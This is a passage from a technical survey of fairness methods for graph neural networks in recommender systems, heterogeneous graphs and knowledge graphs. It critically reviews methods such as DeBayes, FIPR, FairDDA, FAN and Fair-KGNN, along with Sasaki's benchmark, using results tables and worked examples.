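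Whether the neighbourhood summary $p_u$ matters for fairness is debatable. By Bose and Hamilton's argument, a user embedding without gender is enough to make the recommendations independent of gender, whatever the film embeddings contain. Hiding gender in $p_u$ mainly protects the user's privacy from someone who has both the film embeddings and the user's history.

### Methods that accept both kinds of graph

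DeBayes and FIPR, both by Maarten Buyl and Tijl De Bie, run on social networks and on graphs of users and items. Neither needs both ends of an edge to have a sensitive attribute.

*DeBayes* (Buyl and De Bie, 2020) builds on Conditional Network Embedding (CNE), which isn't a GNN. CNE combines a prior with embeddings. The prior gives each edge a probability based on simple facts, such as how many edges each node has, and the embeddings capture whatever the prior doesn't. DeBayes puts the bias into the prior during training and takes it out afterwards.

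For example, suppose a service has 600 men and 400 women, and 80 of the men and 20 of the women have watched a certain film. Ignoring differences in how much people watch, the training prior gives men a 13% chance of watching it and women 5%. The prior already accounts for the gender difference, so the embeddings only need to encode which men and which women watched it. For predictions, DeBayes switches to a prior that gives everyone a 10% chance.

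In a social network, the training prior fixes how many neighbours each node has from each group. In a graph of users and films, it can do the same for each film, since a film's neighbours are users. A user's neighbours are films, which have no group, so for each user the prior only needs to fix the total number of films.

On MovieLens-100k, a smaller version of the dataset, classifiers could guess gender, age and occupation from the DeBayes embeddings no better than chance. The predictions can still be biased, because the prior used for them includes each user's activity level, which can differ between groups. In their later experiments with age groups on the same dataset, Buyl and De Bie found a slightly larger parity gap for DeBayes (0.062) than for plain CNE (0.046).

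The 2020 experiments also included Fairwalk, which was designed for homogeneous graphs. On MovieLens, it narrowed the gap between groups in average predictions, but it also lowered accuracy and made gender easier to guess from the embeddings.

FIPR is a penalty that works with any model that gives each possible edge a probability. Buyl and De Bie (2021), in *The KL-Divergence between a Graph Model and its Fair I-Projection*, first find the fair model $h_F$ that is closest to the current model $h$, and then penalise the distance between the two:

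$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \gamma\, D_{KL}(h_F \,\|\, h)$$

A model counts as fair if its average predicted probability is the same for every category of edge. To reach the fair model $h_F$, FIPR multiplies the odds of all edges in a category by the same factor. This works for any division of edges into categories. In a social network, a category is a pair of groups, such as A–A or A–B, while in a graph of users and films it is the user's group.

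The results on MovieLens-100k, with seven age groups, were mixed. Each gap below is the largest difference between any two groups, shown with the penalty designed to reduce it. The penalty for equal opportunity uses only the real edges.

| Model | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges only | 0.008 → 0.003 | 0.042 → 0.012 |
| CNE | 0.046 → 0.013 | 0.119 → 0.071 |
| Dot product of learned embeddings | 0.024 → 0.034 | 0.035 → 0.010 |
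| Graph autoencoder (a GNN) | 0.029 → 0.041 | 0.049 → 0.030 |

The equal opportunity penalty helped all four models, but the parity penalty did not help the GNN. Accuracy changed little in most cases.

FIPR's parity criterion is also weak for recommendation. If every user sees ten films, men and women necessarily receive recommendations at the same rate, even if their lists have no film in common. A useful measure has to compare the groups film by film.

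### A comparison on LightGCN

Xu and colleagues make this kind of comparison by computing, for each film, the share of men and the share of women who have it among their top ten recommendations. They then use the Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how much the two patterns differ. The result, called the recommendation gap here, is zero if the patterns are identical. The hit gap is the same measure restricted to recommended films that the user actually chose.

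Ten fairness methods were tested, all with LightGCN, and the results were averaged over ten runs. The table shows plain LightGCN and six of the ten methods, with gender as the sensitive attribute. LastFM is a music-listening dataset.

| Method | MovieLens-1M: NDCG | Recommendation gap | Hit gap | LastFM: NDCG | Recommendation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LightGCN | 0.202 | 0.292 | 0.361 | 0.197 | 0.286 |
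| FairGO | 0.182 | 0.273 | 0.338 | 0.169 | 0.263 |
| FDA | 0.187 | 0.264 | 0.344 | 0.170 | 0.229 |
| Bose and Hamilton | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.269 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| FairGNN | 0.196 | 0.147 | 0.261 | 0.188 | 0.137 |
| FairMI | 0.213 | 0.134 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.131 |
| FairDDA | 0.214 | 0.118 | 0.183 | 0.200 | 0.102 |

FairGNN was designed for node classification on homogeneous graphs, but it roughly halved the gap on both datasets, so training against an adversary carries over to bipartite graphs. FairGO barely reduced the gap and had the lowest accuracy. Wu and colleagues, who designed FairGO, had found that it beat Bose and Hamilton's filters, but their test used a different task (predicting ratings) and a different measure (leakage).

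FairMI and FairDDA were slightly more accurate than plain LightGCN on both datasets, although *A Survey of Graph Neural Networks for Recommender Systems* (2021) concluded that fairness in graph neural network recommenders always reduces accuracy.

FairDDA is Xu and colleagues' own method. It trains one set of embeddings for accuracy, one to predict gender, and one for the final recommendations. It then makes an altered copy of the data by removing edges and adjusting features that seem to carry gender, and penalises statistical dependence between the copy's user embeddings and the ones that predict gender. An edge is suspect if its score, relative to the user's other films, is lower in the fair model than in the accurate one. If the relative score falls by 0.2, FairDDA keeps the edge with probability $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%. (Xu and colleagues describe this number as the chance of removal, but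 their formulas use it as the chance of keeping the edge.)

Most of the improvement comes from the penalty. The recommendation gap on MovieLens was 0.118 with the full method, 0.125 without the edge removal, and 0.246 without the penalty. In Lu and colleagues' method for node classification, the edge filter also contributed much less than the fairness penalty on some datasets.

The comparison doesn't report NDCG separately for men and women, so it can't show whether their recommendations are equally good. The hit gap can't show this either, because the divergence normally compares patterns that have each been rescaled to add up to 1. If the two groups' hits follow the same pattern, the groups look the same even when one has half as many hits as the other.

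Second, the results for another attribute, occupation, look unreliable. Plain LightGCN's two gaps for the 21 occupations match its gaps for gender to four decimal places, which is very unlikely unless someone copied them by mistake. FairDDA still had a smaller recommendation gap than FairGNN for occupation (0.213 against 0.263).

### Adding edges for the group with worse recommendations

Boratto and colleagues reproduced a method that targets equal quality directly. It starts from a trained GNN and adds edges between items and users in the group with worse recommendations. The GNN's weights stay fixed, but the new edges change the messages and therefore the recommendations. The method chooses the edges by minimising

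$$\big(\text{NDCG}_1 - \text{NDCG}_2\big)^2 + \beta\, L_{\text{dist}}$$

where the first term is the squared gap between the two groups, computed on held-out interactions with a smooth approximation of NDCG, and $L_{\text{dist}}$ grows with the number of changes to the graph.

Searching all missing edges would be slow, so the method limits the search to some users or items. It can select, for example, users with few interactions, users far from the better-served group, or items that the worse-served group prefers.

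The original study covered three older GNNs and two datasets. Boratto and colleagues extended the evaluation to 11 GNNs, five other models and five datasets, which cover films, music, clothing rental, and places visited in New York and Tokyo. They found that the method worked consistently for accurate models and large datasets, but not that it worked in general. The clothing dataset, for instance, has only 43,770 interactions.

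The method also requires a model that uses the graph when it makes recommendations. Two of the 11 GNNs use the graph only in training, so adding edges afterwards doesn't affect them. Boratto and colleagues retrained these two, and the five models that aren't GNNs, on graphs augmented using other GNNs, and report that this transfer raises new research problems.

A related method, GNNUERS, explains unfairness instead of correcting it. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), it finds the smallest set of user–item edges whose removal would reduce the unfairness to an acceptable level. A platform could use this to see which behaviour in its data causes the unfairness.

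### Fairness for those who provide the items

In *FairRec*, Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020) examined how recommendations divide attention among providers. When each customer got the 20 items with the highest predicted relevance, the least-exposed half of artists on Last.fm received 11% of all recommendations. On Google Local, the least-exposed half of businesses received 5% with one scoring model and 32% with another.

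FairRec, which isn't a GNN, takes relevance scores from any model and divides the recommendations among the items. With $m$ customers, $n$ items and $k$ recommendations per customer, the largest minimum exposure a platform could guarantee every item is $\lfloor km/n \rfloor$. FairRec guarantees this minimum for most providers. The minimum is 261 recommendations per business in the Google Local data but 2 per artist on Last.fm, which has far more artists than customers.

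It also limits the harm to customers. No customer would prefer another customer's list to their own once that list's best item is removed. Recommending the least-exposed items to everyone would also equalise exposure, but Patro and colleagues show that this gives some customers much worse lists than others.

Improving fairness for one side can reduce it for the other. In experiments with a re-ranking method on the Epinions and Gowalla datasets, *CPFair* (2022) found that optimising only for providers tended to harm fairness between users more than optimising only for users harmed fairness between providers. *PBiLoss* (2025) addresses the item side of graph-based recommenders by adding a training penalty that accounts for popularity.

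### Individual fairness for users

FairRec's guarantee to customers is a form of individual fairness because it compares lists person by person, without using groups. *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (2026) combines the similarity between users with differences in how well the recommender serves them. *A Counterfactual Approach for Addressing Individual User Unfairness in Collaborative Recommender System* (2026) uses counterfactuals to reduce unfairness to individuals.

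Measuring similarity is a particular problem in user-item graphs because it usually relies on shared items, which the recommender also learns from. People with unusual tastes resemble few other users, if any, so a fairness rule that compares similar users hardly protects them, even though they are among the most likely to get poor recommendations. Basing similarity on other information, such as how many items each person has rated, would cover them.

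### Projecting the graph onto users

A bipartite graph can be turned into a homogeneous one by linking users who share an item and then removing the items. Every remaining node is a user and can have a gender, so dyadic fairness is meaningful again and methods for homogeneous graphs can work.

The most obvious loss from projection is the recommendation task. A model of the projected graph can predict links between users but can't recommend a film, and the graph has no providers whose exposure one could measure. Making the links between users fairer also doesn't necessarily make film recommendations fairer.

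The projection also hides which items people share. Ana, Ben and Carl form the same triangle whether all three watched one film or each pair had a different film in common.

In dense data, the projection loses most of its structure too. MovieLens-1M has 6,040 users, 3,706 films and about a million ratings, an average of about 270 per film. A film rated by 270 users links about 36,000 pairs of users. Across all films, that makes at least 134 million links, but there are only 18 million distinct pairs, so the average pair shares at least seven films. The projection would probably join most users to most others, and the share of same-gender edges would be close to the 59% expected from random pairing.

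Keeping only pairs of users who share many films would make the graph depend on an arbitrary cut-off, as do the graphs that researchers build from tables. Weighting each edge by the number of shared films keeps more information but still loses which films were shared.

Wu and colleagues' leakage figures suggest why this matters for fairness. With a GCN, the AUC for predicting a person's gender was 68% from the films they rated and only 58% from the users two steps away. The projection keeps those users and drops the films, so a method that runs on it can't correct the films' embeddings, which contain more information about gender.

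### Tasks other than recommendation

Chen and colleagues list only link prediction for the methods that support bipartite graphs, but some of the experiments cover a different task. Bose and Hamilton predict which rating a user gave a film in MovieLens-1M. This is link classification, because the edges are already known. FairGO also predicts ratings in its experiments, but as numbers rather than classes.

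Both papers measure fairness mainly by leakage. Bose and Hamilton also compare the average ratings that the model predicts for men and women for each film, and report that their filters greatly reduced the difference. The same measure would suit other labelled edges between people and things, such as a bank's risk scores for card payments to shops.

None of these experiments classifies users, for example to detect fraudulent accounts based on which shops they pay. FairGNN's adversary could be used for this task but FairSIN's correction could not, as in the earlier example of patients and drugs.

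## What exists for heterogeneous graphs and knowledge graphs?

A graph of users and films has two node types and one edge type, but a heterogeneous graph can have many of each. In a career network, for example, people attend schools, hold jobs and live in towns. Only the people have a gender, and few of the edges join two people.

### What several types change

A GNN for such a graph has to treat edges according to their meaning. The relational graph convolutional network (RGCN), a standard choice, learns a separate weight matrix $W_r$ for each relation $r$:

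$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\Big(W_0^{(l)} h_v^{(l)} + \sum_{r}\sum_{u \in N_r(v)} \frac{1}{|N(v)|}\, W_r^{(l)} h_u^{(l)}\Big)$$

Here $N_r(v)$ is the set of neighbours that relation $r$ connects to node $v$, $W_0$ multiplies the node's own vector, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. Another model, CompGCN, learns an embedding for each relation and combines it with the neighbour's embedding to form the message.

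Several methods for homogeneous graphs are hard to apply to heterogeneous graphs and knowledge graphs. SF-GNN and FairDrop identify edges within a group, but an edge between a person and a school can't be classified as within or between genders, because a school has no gender. FairGuide adds edges, which means suggesting friends in a friendship network but could mean inventing a degree or a job in a career network. NIFTY flips the gender value in a node's features, but many knowledge graphs store gender as an edge, such as (Ana, has gender, female), so flipping it means moving that edge to a different node.

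Storing gender as a fact also makes "female" a neighbour of every woman in the graph. Any two women are then two steps apart, and two rounds of message passing are enough to mix their features. Deleting the gender facts removes this shortcut but leaves longer chains, such as the one from person to school to occupation. Suppose two schools have these graduates:

| School | Graduates | Women | Share who become engineers |
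|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 90 | 10% |
| South | 100 | 30 | 40% |

Suppose also that men and women from the same school are equally likely to become engineers. A model without access to gender could give every graduate their school's rate. Women would then get an average probability of 17.5% and men 36%. The gap comes from two relations together, so checking only the edges between schools and occupations would not reveal it. Whether to correct it depends on why so few women went to South.

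### Methods for heterogeneous networks

Researchers have tried to correct for bias in heterogeneous networks by changing how random walks sample the graph, projecting the finished embeddings, or changing the GNN. They tested these methods on automated career counselling, in which a system suggests occupations to people.

Random walks on a heterogeneous graph usually follow a meta-path, a fixed sequence of node types such as person–occupation–person. If five men and three women are engineers, a walk that leaves the "engineer" node reaches a man 62.5% of the time. A fair sampler could lower this to 50% by picking a gender first and then a person, as Fairwalk does. This method can only apply to steps that end at a person.

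Projection starts from a direction $g$ of length 1 that separates men's embeddings from women's, and removes it from every embedding $z$:

$$z' = z - (z \cdot g)\,g$$

If men and women differ only in the first coordinate, this sets that coordinate to zero. It works for occupations as well as people if their embeddings share one space. But it removes only one direction, and the other coordinates together may still reveal gender.

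In *A Flexible Debiasing Framework for Fair Heterogeneous Information Network Embedding*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023) combine two of the approaches in a method called FairHGNN. It changes how walks along meta-paths sample nodes and constrains the GNN with the Wasserstein distance, which EDITS also uses. They report that it improved fairness on real datasets while the embeddings remained useful.

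*FairHELP* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2023) presents a fairness method for link prediction. Chen and colleagues list it as an in-training method, and it is the only one in their table with a tick for heterogeneous graphs. It has crosses for bipartite graphs and knowledge graphs, probably because nobody had tested it on them.

The definition of fairness depends on which links the model predicts. For links between people and jobs or films, one can compare the rates at which the model links women and men to each job or film. Dyadic fairness applies only to links between people, so it does not cover a link between a school and a town, even though that link can affect predictions about the people at the school.

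Work on fair clustering of these graphs is harder to find. The closest is *属性公平的异质信息网络上的社区搜索算法* (2023), a Chinese paper on attribute-fair community search. Community search looks for closely connected groups that meet given conditions, rather than dividing all the nodes into groups as clustering does. The paper counts two nodes as neighbours if a chosen meta-path connects them, and it looks for fair versions of a core, a group in which every node has at least $k$ such neighbours. Much of its contribution is a faster search, since checking every core and all its subgraphs would take too long. The method enumerates groups directly, without a GNN.

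### How a knowledge graph embedding predicts facts

Most of the research on knowledge graphs concerns embeddings learned with a scoring function instead of message passing. The function takes the embeddings of a subject, a relation and an object, and scores how likely the triple is to be true. Training raises the scores of known facts and lowers the scores of false triples, which are made by replacing the subject or object of a known fact with a random one.

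TransE, the simplest well-known method, learns embeddings so that the subject's plus the relation's is close to the object's. Suppose Ana is at (1, 2) and "has profession" is (2, −1). Their sum is (3, 1), so if "doctor" is at (3, 1.2) and "nurse" is at (1, 1.5), the model predicts that Ana is a doctor. Ana's own embedding is much closer to "nurse", but the model doesn't use that distance to make the prediction.

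TransE tends to separate people by gender because every woman's embedding plus "has gender" must land near "female", which pushes all women's embeddings close together. Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, point out this problem with relations in which many subjects share one object. They use two later methods, TransH and TransD, which first project the embeddings in a way that depends on the relation. Two women can then be close together for "has gender" and far apart for "has profession".

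The data also affects how biased the embeddings are. If nearly all the presidents in a graph are men, the embeddings will probably associate "president" with "male". *The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (2022), a survey of social bias in knowledge graphs, finds evidence that embeddings reproduce or amplify such biases.

### Measuring bias by moving a person

Comparing a man's profession scores with a woman's is a poor test for gender bias. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019) tried it on Wikidata with Barack and Michelle Obama in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*. "Military commander" ranked among the 20 most female professions, although the graph had 1,077 male military commanders and no female ones. "Supervillain" and "ballet dancer" were among the most male. With Donald and Melania Trump, the lists were almost entirely different. Averaging over many couples wouldn't help, because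 it would mostly show whether the model gives people high scores for the jobs they have.

Fisher and colleagues instead move one person's embedding towards "male" and see how that person's profession scores change. Let $g$ be the scoring function, $e_j$ the embedding of person $j$, and $r_g$ and $r_p$ the relations "has gender" and "has profession". The move is a small step that raises the score for "male" relative to the score for "female":

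$$m = g(e_j, r_g, e_{\text{male}}) - g(e_j, r_g, e_{\text{female}}), \qquad e_j' = e_j + \alpha\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial e_j}$$

The bias of profession $p$ is the average change in its score over all $J$ people in the graph:

$$b_p = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j}\Big[g(e_j', r_p, e_p) - g(e_j, r_p, e_p)\Big]$$

A positive $b_p$ means that making people "more male" makes the profession more likely. Some of the results for Wikidata, with female scores shown as negative, are:

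| Profession | Bias | Men | Women | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 | 4% |
| Engineer | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 | 4% |
| Priest | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 | 1% |
| Nurse | −0.108 | 212 | 1,896 | 90% |
| Activist | −0.110 | 1,344 | 2,102 | 61% |
| Homekeeper | −0.120 | 1 | 322 | 100% |

The scores mostly follow the counts, but bankers, for example, get a more male score than priests even though a larger share of bankers are women. Fisher and colleagues note that the many connections in a graph make this hard to explain. They also found biases by religion, ethnicity and nationality. Such biases could matter if someone used the embeddings to check new facts, because a true statement that a woman is a politician would get a lower score than the same statement about a man.

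The measure is simpler than it looks. With TransE, Fisher and colleagues compute the score as the dot product $(e_j + r)\cdot e_p$, so the formula reduces to

$$b_p = \alpha\,(e_{\text{male}} - e_{\text{female}})\cdot e_p$$

The person's embedding drops out of the formula, so the result is the same for everyone and averaging has no effect. The measure only shows whether the profession's embedding points more towards "male" or "female". This is close to the usual test for word embeddings, a test Fisher and colleagues consider unsuitable for knowledge graphs. Their other scoring function, ComplEx, is also linear in the person's embedding, so that embedding drops out there too, though the two relations remain in the formula.

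### Which relations to correct

Fisher and colleagues chose the sensitive attributes themselves. In *Towards Automatic Bias Detection in Knowledge Graphs*, Keidar, Zhong and colleagues (2021) argue that people who choose these attributes by intuition may miss less obvious sources of bias, such as postcodes or first names. They propose scoring many relations and letting a person decide which ones to correct.

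They trained a classifier to predict professions from embeddings and used three measures. The first adds up the statistical parity gaps for all professions, so its maximum is 2. The second is called predictive parity, but its formula compares people with the same true profession, so it is a sum of equal opportunity gaps. The third is Fisher and colleagues' measure.

On Freebase15k-237, the parity score for nationality ranged from 0.28 to 0.36 across embedding methods, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 for gender. Nationality also had the largest equal opportunity gaps. Keidar and colleagues suggest that nationality may need correcting. On the third measure, gender scored highest for two of the four embedding methods and spoken languages scored highest for the other two.

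The comparison between nationality and gender may be misleading because some nationalities are rare. Keidar and colleagues kept any value that appeared at least ten times in the test set. If a classifier assigned people to six equally likely professions at random, a group of ten people would have an expected parity score of about 0.6. Gender has two large groups, so chance affects its parity score much less.

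On Wikidata5m, a larger dataset, the relation with the highest parity score was the position someone plays on a sports team, at 1.1 to 1.3. That relation is reasonable to use when predicting someone's profession. Keidar and colleagues suggest correcting only for first names, which scored 0.5 to 0.6, because a name should not normally affect someone's job. A high score therefore doesn't show whether a relation is a source of unfairness or a legitimate clue.

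### Filtering gender out of the embeddings

Arduini and colleagues remove gender from finished embeddings with a method called FAN, for Filtering Adversarial Network. A filter $F$ takes an embedding $h$ and returns a changed version, and a second network $D$ tries to guess the person's gender $y$ from the result. The objective is

$$\min_F \max_D\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert F(h) - h\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[y \log D(F(h)) + (1-y)\log(1 - D(F(h)))\big]$$

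The first term keeps the filtered embedding close to the original, and the second hides gender. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more weight to the second term. Bose and Hamilton's filters preserve information by continuing to train on the main task, which requires the graph's edges. FAN needs only the embeddings and the gender labels, so it can run on the output of any embedding method.

Arduini and colleagues took three attempts to prepare their data. They began with about 10 million triples about people from the United States in DBpedia, a knowledge graph built from Wikipedia. Half of these came from a few relations with little meaning, such as links between pages. Removing the most frequent of those left 2 million triples, but the same occupation still appeared under several names and in several relations. The final version had about 200,000 triples, 11 relations cleaned by hand and 44 occupations.

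They then trained new classifiers to predict gender and occupation from the embeddings. Random guessing would get gender right 50% of the time.

| Embedding | Accuracy for | Unfiltered | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransH, 999 rounds | Gender | 67% | 52% | 54% |
| | Occupation | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| TransD, 912 rounds | Gender | 68% | 51% | 51% |
| | Occupation | 49% | 43% | 43% |

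With the filter, gender became almost impossible to guess. The filter didn't harm the prediction of occupations with TransH, but with TransD, accuracy fell by five to eight percentage points across the four tests. Arduini and colleagues nevertheless write that the filter did no harm to this task. They also found that gender was easier to guess for people with more connections, and that the filter worked for people with many connections and people with few.

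The experiment measures only leakage. Arduini and colleagues don't report whether filtering made the occupation classifier treat men and women more equally, although the result for gender suggests that it should. They describe the paper as work in progress, and it uses one dataset and one sensitive attribute.

Fisher and co-authors also proposed an adversarial method in 2020, which Chen and colleagues list as DKGE. It trains the embeddings so that they don't encode information from triples that a designer marks as biased.

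### Fair-KGNN: correcting a chain of relations

Filtering people's embeddings doesn't change the embeddings of occupations. Chuang, Lai and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* that such a filter therefore misses the association between "engineer" and "male" that arises along the chain from occupation to person to gender. Their method, Fair-KGNN, adds a penalty to a GNN that keeps node and edge types. They tested it with RGCN and CompGCN.

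For an occupation $c$ and a gender $s$, Fair-KGNN multiplies four embeddings coordinate by coordinate:

$$\Phi_s = h_c \odot h_{r_c} \odot h_{r_s} \odot h_s$$

where $r_c$ and $r_s$ are the relations "has occupation" and "has gender". The first part of the penalty is the size of $\Phi_{\text{male}} - \Phi_{\text{female}}$, which should be small for every occupation. A model could achieve this by giving "male" and "female" the same embedding, but it would then be unable to predict anyone's gender, which is one of the facts in the graph. The penalty therefore divides by a second part, which grows with the distance between the two genders' embeddings.

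The two parts make sense together because the difference can also be written as

$$\Phi_{\text{male}} - \Phi_{\text{female}} = h_c \odot h_{r_c} \odot h_{r_s} \odot (h_{\text{male}} - h_{\text{female}})$$

When "male" and "female" must stay apart, the product can be small only if the other embeddings are close to zero in the coordinates where the genders differ. The method thus favors storing gender and occupation in separate coordinates.

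Chuang and colleagues measured the statistical parity gap in two ways. The occupation gap measures whether the occupations themselves are associated with a gender. The person gap measures whether the occupations that the model predicts for people are. On the NBA data, nationality replaces gender and salary band replaces occupation. They measured accuracy by mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

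| Method | Freebase: MRR | Occupation gap | Person gap | NBA: MRR | Salary gap | Person gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.161 | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.208 | 0.236 | 0.257 |
| DistMult | 0.151 | 0.028 | 0.040 | 0.223 | 0.043 | 0.021 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.135 | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.276 | 0.114 | 0.086 |
| RGCN | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.247 | 0.079 | 0.157 |
| Fair-KGNN with RGCN | 0.171 | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.244 | 0.025 | 0.033 |
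| CompGCN | 0.222 | 0.034 | 0.051 | 0.349 | 0.136 | 0.250 |
| Fair-KGNN with CompGCN | 0.224 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.346 | 0.071 | 0.126 |

Fair-KGNN reduced the gaps of both GNNs on these two datasets and on a third made from Pokec, with almost no change in accuracy. RGCN adds message passing to DistMult's scoring function, and on Freebase this raised the person gap from 0.040 to 0.141, in line with the results for social networks.

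The results favour Fair-KGNN less when the comparison includes methods without message passing. Plain TransE had a smaller person gap on Freebase than either version, though it was less accurate than both. The person gap also seems more important than the occupation gap. By the same argument as for Bose and Hamilton's filters, removing gender from people's embeddings is enough to make the predictions for them independent of gender. The occupation gap matters mainly if someone uses the occupations' embeddings for another purpose, such as in a search engine.

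Two other details weaken the evidence. The gaps are averages over all occupations, so a gap of 30 points in one occupation out of 100 would add only 0.003 to the average. The paper also gives two values for CompGCN's person gap on Freebase, 0.051 in the main comparison and 0.001 in a later table. If 0.001 is right, Fair-KGNN widened that gap.

### The benchmark on YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata

Yuya Sasaki's *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* is the largest test of fairness-aware GNNs on this kind of data. Chuang and colleagues had evaluated such methods on knowledge graphs three years earlier, although Sasaki writes that no previous study had done so. The two works overlap little because Sasaki studies node classification and converts the knowledge graphs into homogeneous ones.

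The conversion first extracts every person in the knowledge graph, then their profiles and the relationships between them, such as parent and child or siblings. Finally, it makes each person a node, turns their profile into binary features, and turns each relationship into an unlabeled, undirected edge.

| Graph | People | Edges | Sensitive attribute | Label to predict | People with both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
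| YAGO | 127,752 | 349,942 | Western or other nationality | Politics and academia, or arts | 57,200 |
| DBpedia | 152,035 | 426,851 | Western or other nationality | Politics and academia, or arts | 3,257 |
| Wikidata | 1,108,347 | 4,857,725 | Gender | Politician or not | 85,725 |

Wikidata has more than eight times as many nodes as AMiner-L, the largest graph in Dong and colleagues' 2024 benchmark. But only 8% of the people in Wikidata and 2% of those in DBpedia have both a known gender and a label. The test set contains a fifth of the nodes, so the DBpedia results depend on about 650 people.

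Sasaki compared eight methods, including a plain GNN. FairGNN, NIFTY, FairSIN and FairGB intervene during training. Undersampling, FairDrop and BIND change the data first: undersampling leaves out part of the training data, FairDrop removes edges, and BIND removes nodes that it identifies as causes of bias. Each method ran with four GNNs (GCN, GAT, GraphSAGE and H2GCN, which suits graphs whose neighbours often differ) and three rules for when to stop training. The rules choose the point with the best accuracy, the best F1 score, or the best value of a mixed measure:

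$$(\text{accuracy} + \text{F1}) - 0.5\,(\Delta_{SP} + \Delta_{EO})$$

That makes 96 combinations, and Sasaki ran each one five times on the three new graphs and six existing ones. Not all of them finished. FairGB ran out of memory on all three knowledge graphs and the two larger Pokec graphs, even on a processor with 48 gigabytes. BIND took more than 24 hours on every graph except two Pokec samples with fewer than 8,000 people each. NIFTY also sometimes ran out of memory. Only five fairness methods therefore produced results on the knowledge graphs.

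The table shows accuracy and then ΔSP for a GCN whose training stopped at the best accuracy. The first row is calculated from the label counts for a model that gives everyone the more common label.

| Method | YAGO | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same label for everyone | 51.9% / 0% | 61.1% / 0% | 66.8% / 0% |
| Plain GCN | 69.9% / 24.4% | 54.9% / 10.0% | 67.1% / 2.0% |
| FairGNN | 66.5% / 18.8% | 56.7% / 13.9% | 66.5% / 0.2% |
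| NIFTY | 71.3% / 23.1% | 59.1% / 14.7% | 67.8% / 5.4% |
| FairSIN | 71.1% / 22.1% | 60.0% / 18.0% | 73.0% / 21.1% |
| Undersampling | 69.5% / 23.6% | 56.7% / 11.9% | 72.2% / 19.5% |
| FairDrop | 61.6% / 12.5% | 56.0% / 7.1% | 66.7% / 2.0% |

On YAGO, FairDrop halved the gap but lost about eight points of accuracy, while NIFTY and FairSIN gained a little accuracy and barely changed the gap. On DBpedia, no method was as accurate as predicting the same label for everyone, so those gaps are weak evidence about fairness.

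The small gaps on Wikidata are also misleading. The plain GCN, FairGNN and FairDrop were about as accurate as a model that labels everyone a politician, and they probably did nearly the same. Such a model would have an F1 score of 80.1%, which matches the plain GCN's score if the benchmark's table has swapped its F1 and AUC rows. The rows seem to be swapped for Credit too, where the one labelled AUC is close to the F1 score of a model that gives everyone the same label. The two methods that were better at distinguishing politicians from other people had gaps of around 20 points.

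### Why accuracy and fairness conflict there

Sasaki's main finding is that accuracy and fairness conflict more clearly on knowledge graphs than on older datasets. Across the combinations of method, GNN and stopping rule, the correlation between AUC and ΔSP was 0.87 on Wikidata, 0.70 on DBpedia and 0.68 on YAGO, so the more accurate combinations tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was between −0.23 and 0.38 on the four Pokec graphs and 0.05 on Bail. But it was 0.62 on Credit, another older dataset, so the conflict isn't limited to knowledge graphs.

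For Wikidata, much of the conflict comes from the labels. About 77% of the men with known labels are politicians, compared with 21% of the women. A perfect classifier would therefore have a ΔSP of 56 points, and a model can only become much more accurate by widening its gap. Equal opportunity would be a better test, since a perfect classifier satisfies it. Even so, the correlation between accuracy and ΔEO was 0.65, perhaps because models that classify everyone as a politician also have a ΔEO near zero.

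In YAGO, by contrast, 49% of people with Western nationalities and 47% of those with other nationalities are in politics or academia, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of only two points. The plain GCN's gap was 24 points, and its ΔEO was 33. The conflict on YAGO therefore comes from how these models make their predictions, and a better model might avoid it. YAGO is probably the most useful of the three graphs for comparing fairness methods.

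Sasaki attributed 47% of the variation in ΔSP on knowledge graphs to the stopping rule, 49% to the method and 4% to the GNN. On social networks, the stopping rule accounted for 15%. Researchers who stop their own method at its fairest point and competing methods at their most accurate could therefore report a large improvement that has little to do with the method.

Sasaki also counted the combinations that no other combination beat on all five measures. FairDrop had the most on each of the three knowledge graphs, with 17 on DBpedia, 13 on Wikidata and 6 on YAGO. This is weaker support for FairDrop than it seems, because a model that gives everyone the same label has fairness gaps of zero, which no other model can beat.

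### What flattening removes

Flattening a typed graph into a homogeneous one lets researchers use existing methods unchanged. Sasaki chose unlabeled, undirected edges because most fair GNNs assume them. The results cover only node classification with homogeneous methods on data from knowledge graphs. They don't show how these methods would perform with an RGCN, or whether the methods would make the prediction of missing facts fairer.

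The conversion discards the meaning and direction of the edges. Marie Curie was Pierre Curie's wife and Irène Joliot-Curie's mother, but both relationships become the same kind of edge. A model therefore can't learn whether a parent's or a spouse's occupation better predicts a person's own. Without direction, it also can't tell parents from children.

Flattening also removes every node that isn't a person. A university or town can be kept as a feature of the people associated with it, but it no longer has its own embedding or connections. If the original graph records that two schools belong to the same church, a typed GNN could use that fact to connect their graduates, which may help or hurt. The flattened graph no longer contains that fact.

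The third is the set of tasks. Flattening turns occupation from a node into a label, so the graph no longer supports predicting links between people and occupations or measuring the occupation gap that Fair-KGNN corrects.

A designer could keep more of the structure by linking people through a meta-path, such as person–school–person. But this has the same drawbacks as projecting a user–film graph onto the users, and each meta-path gives a different graph. Links through schools may be strongly homophilous by gender while links through birthplaces are barely homophilous, so a method that looks fair on one graph may not look fair on the other.

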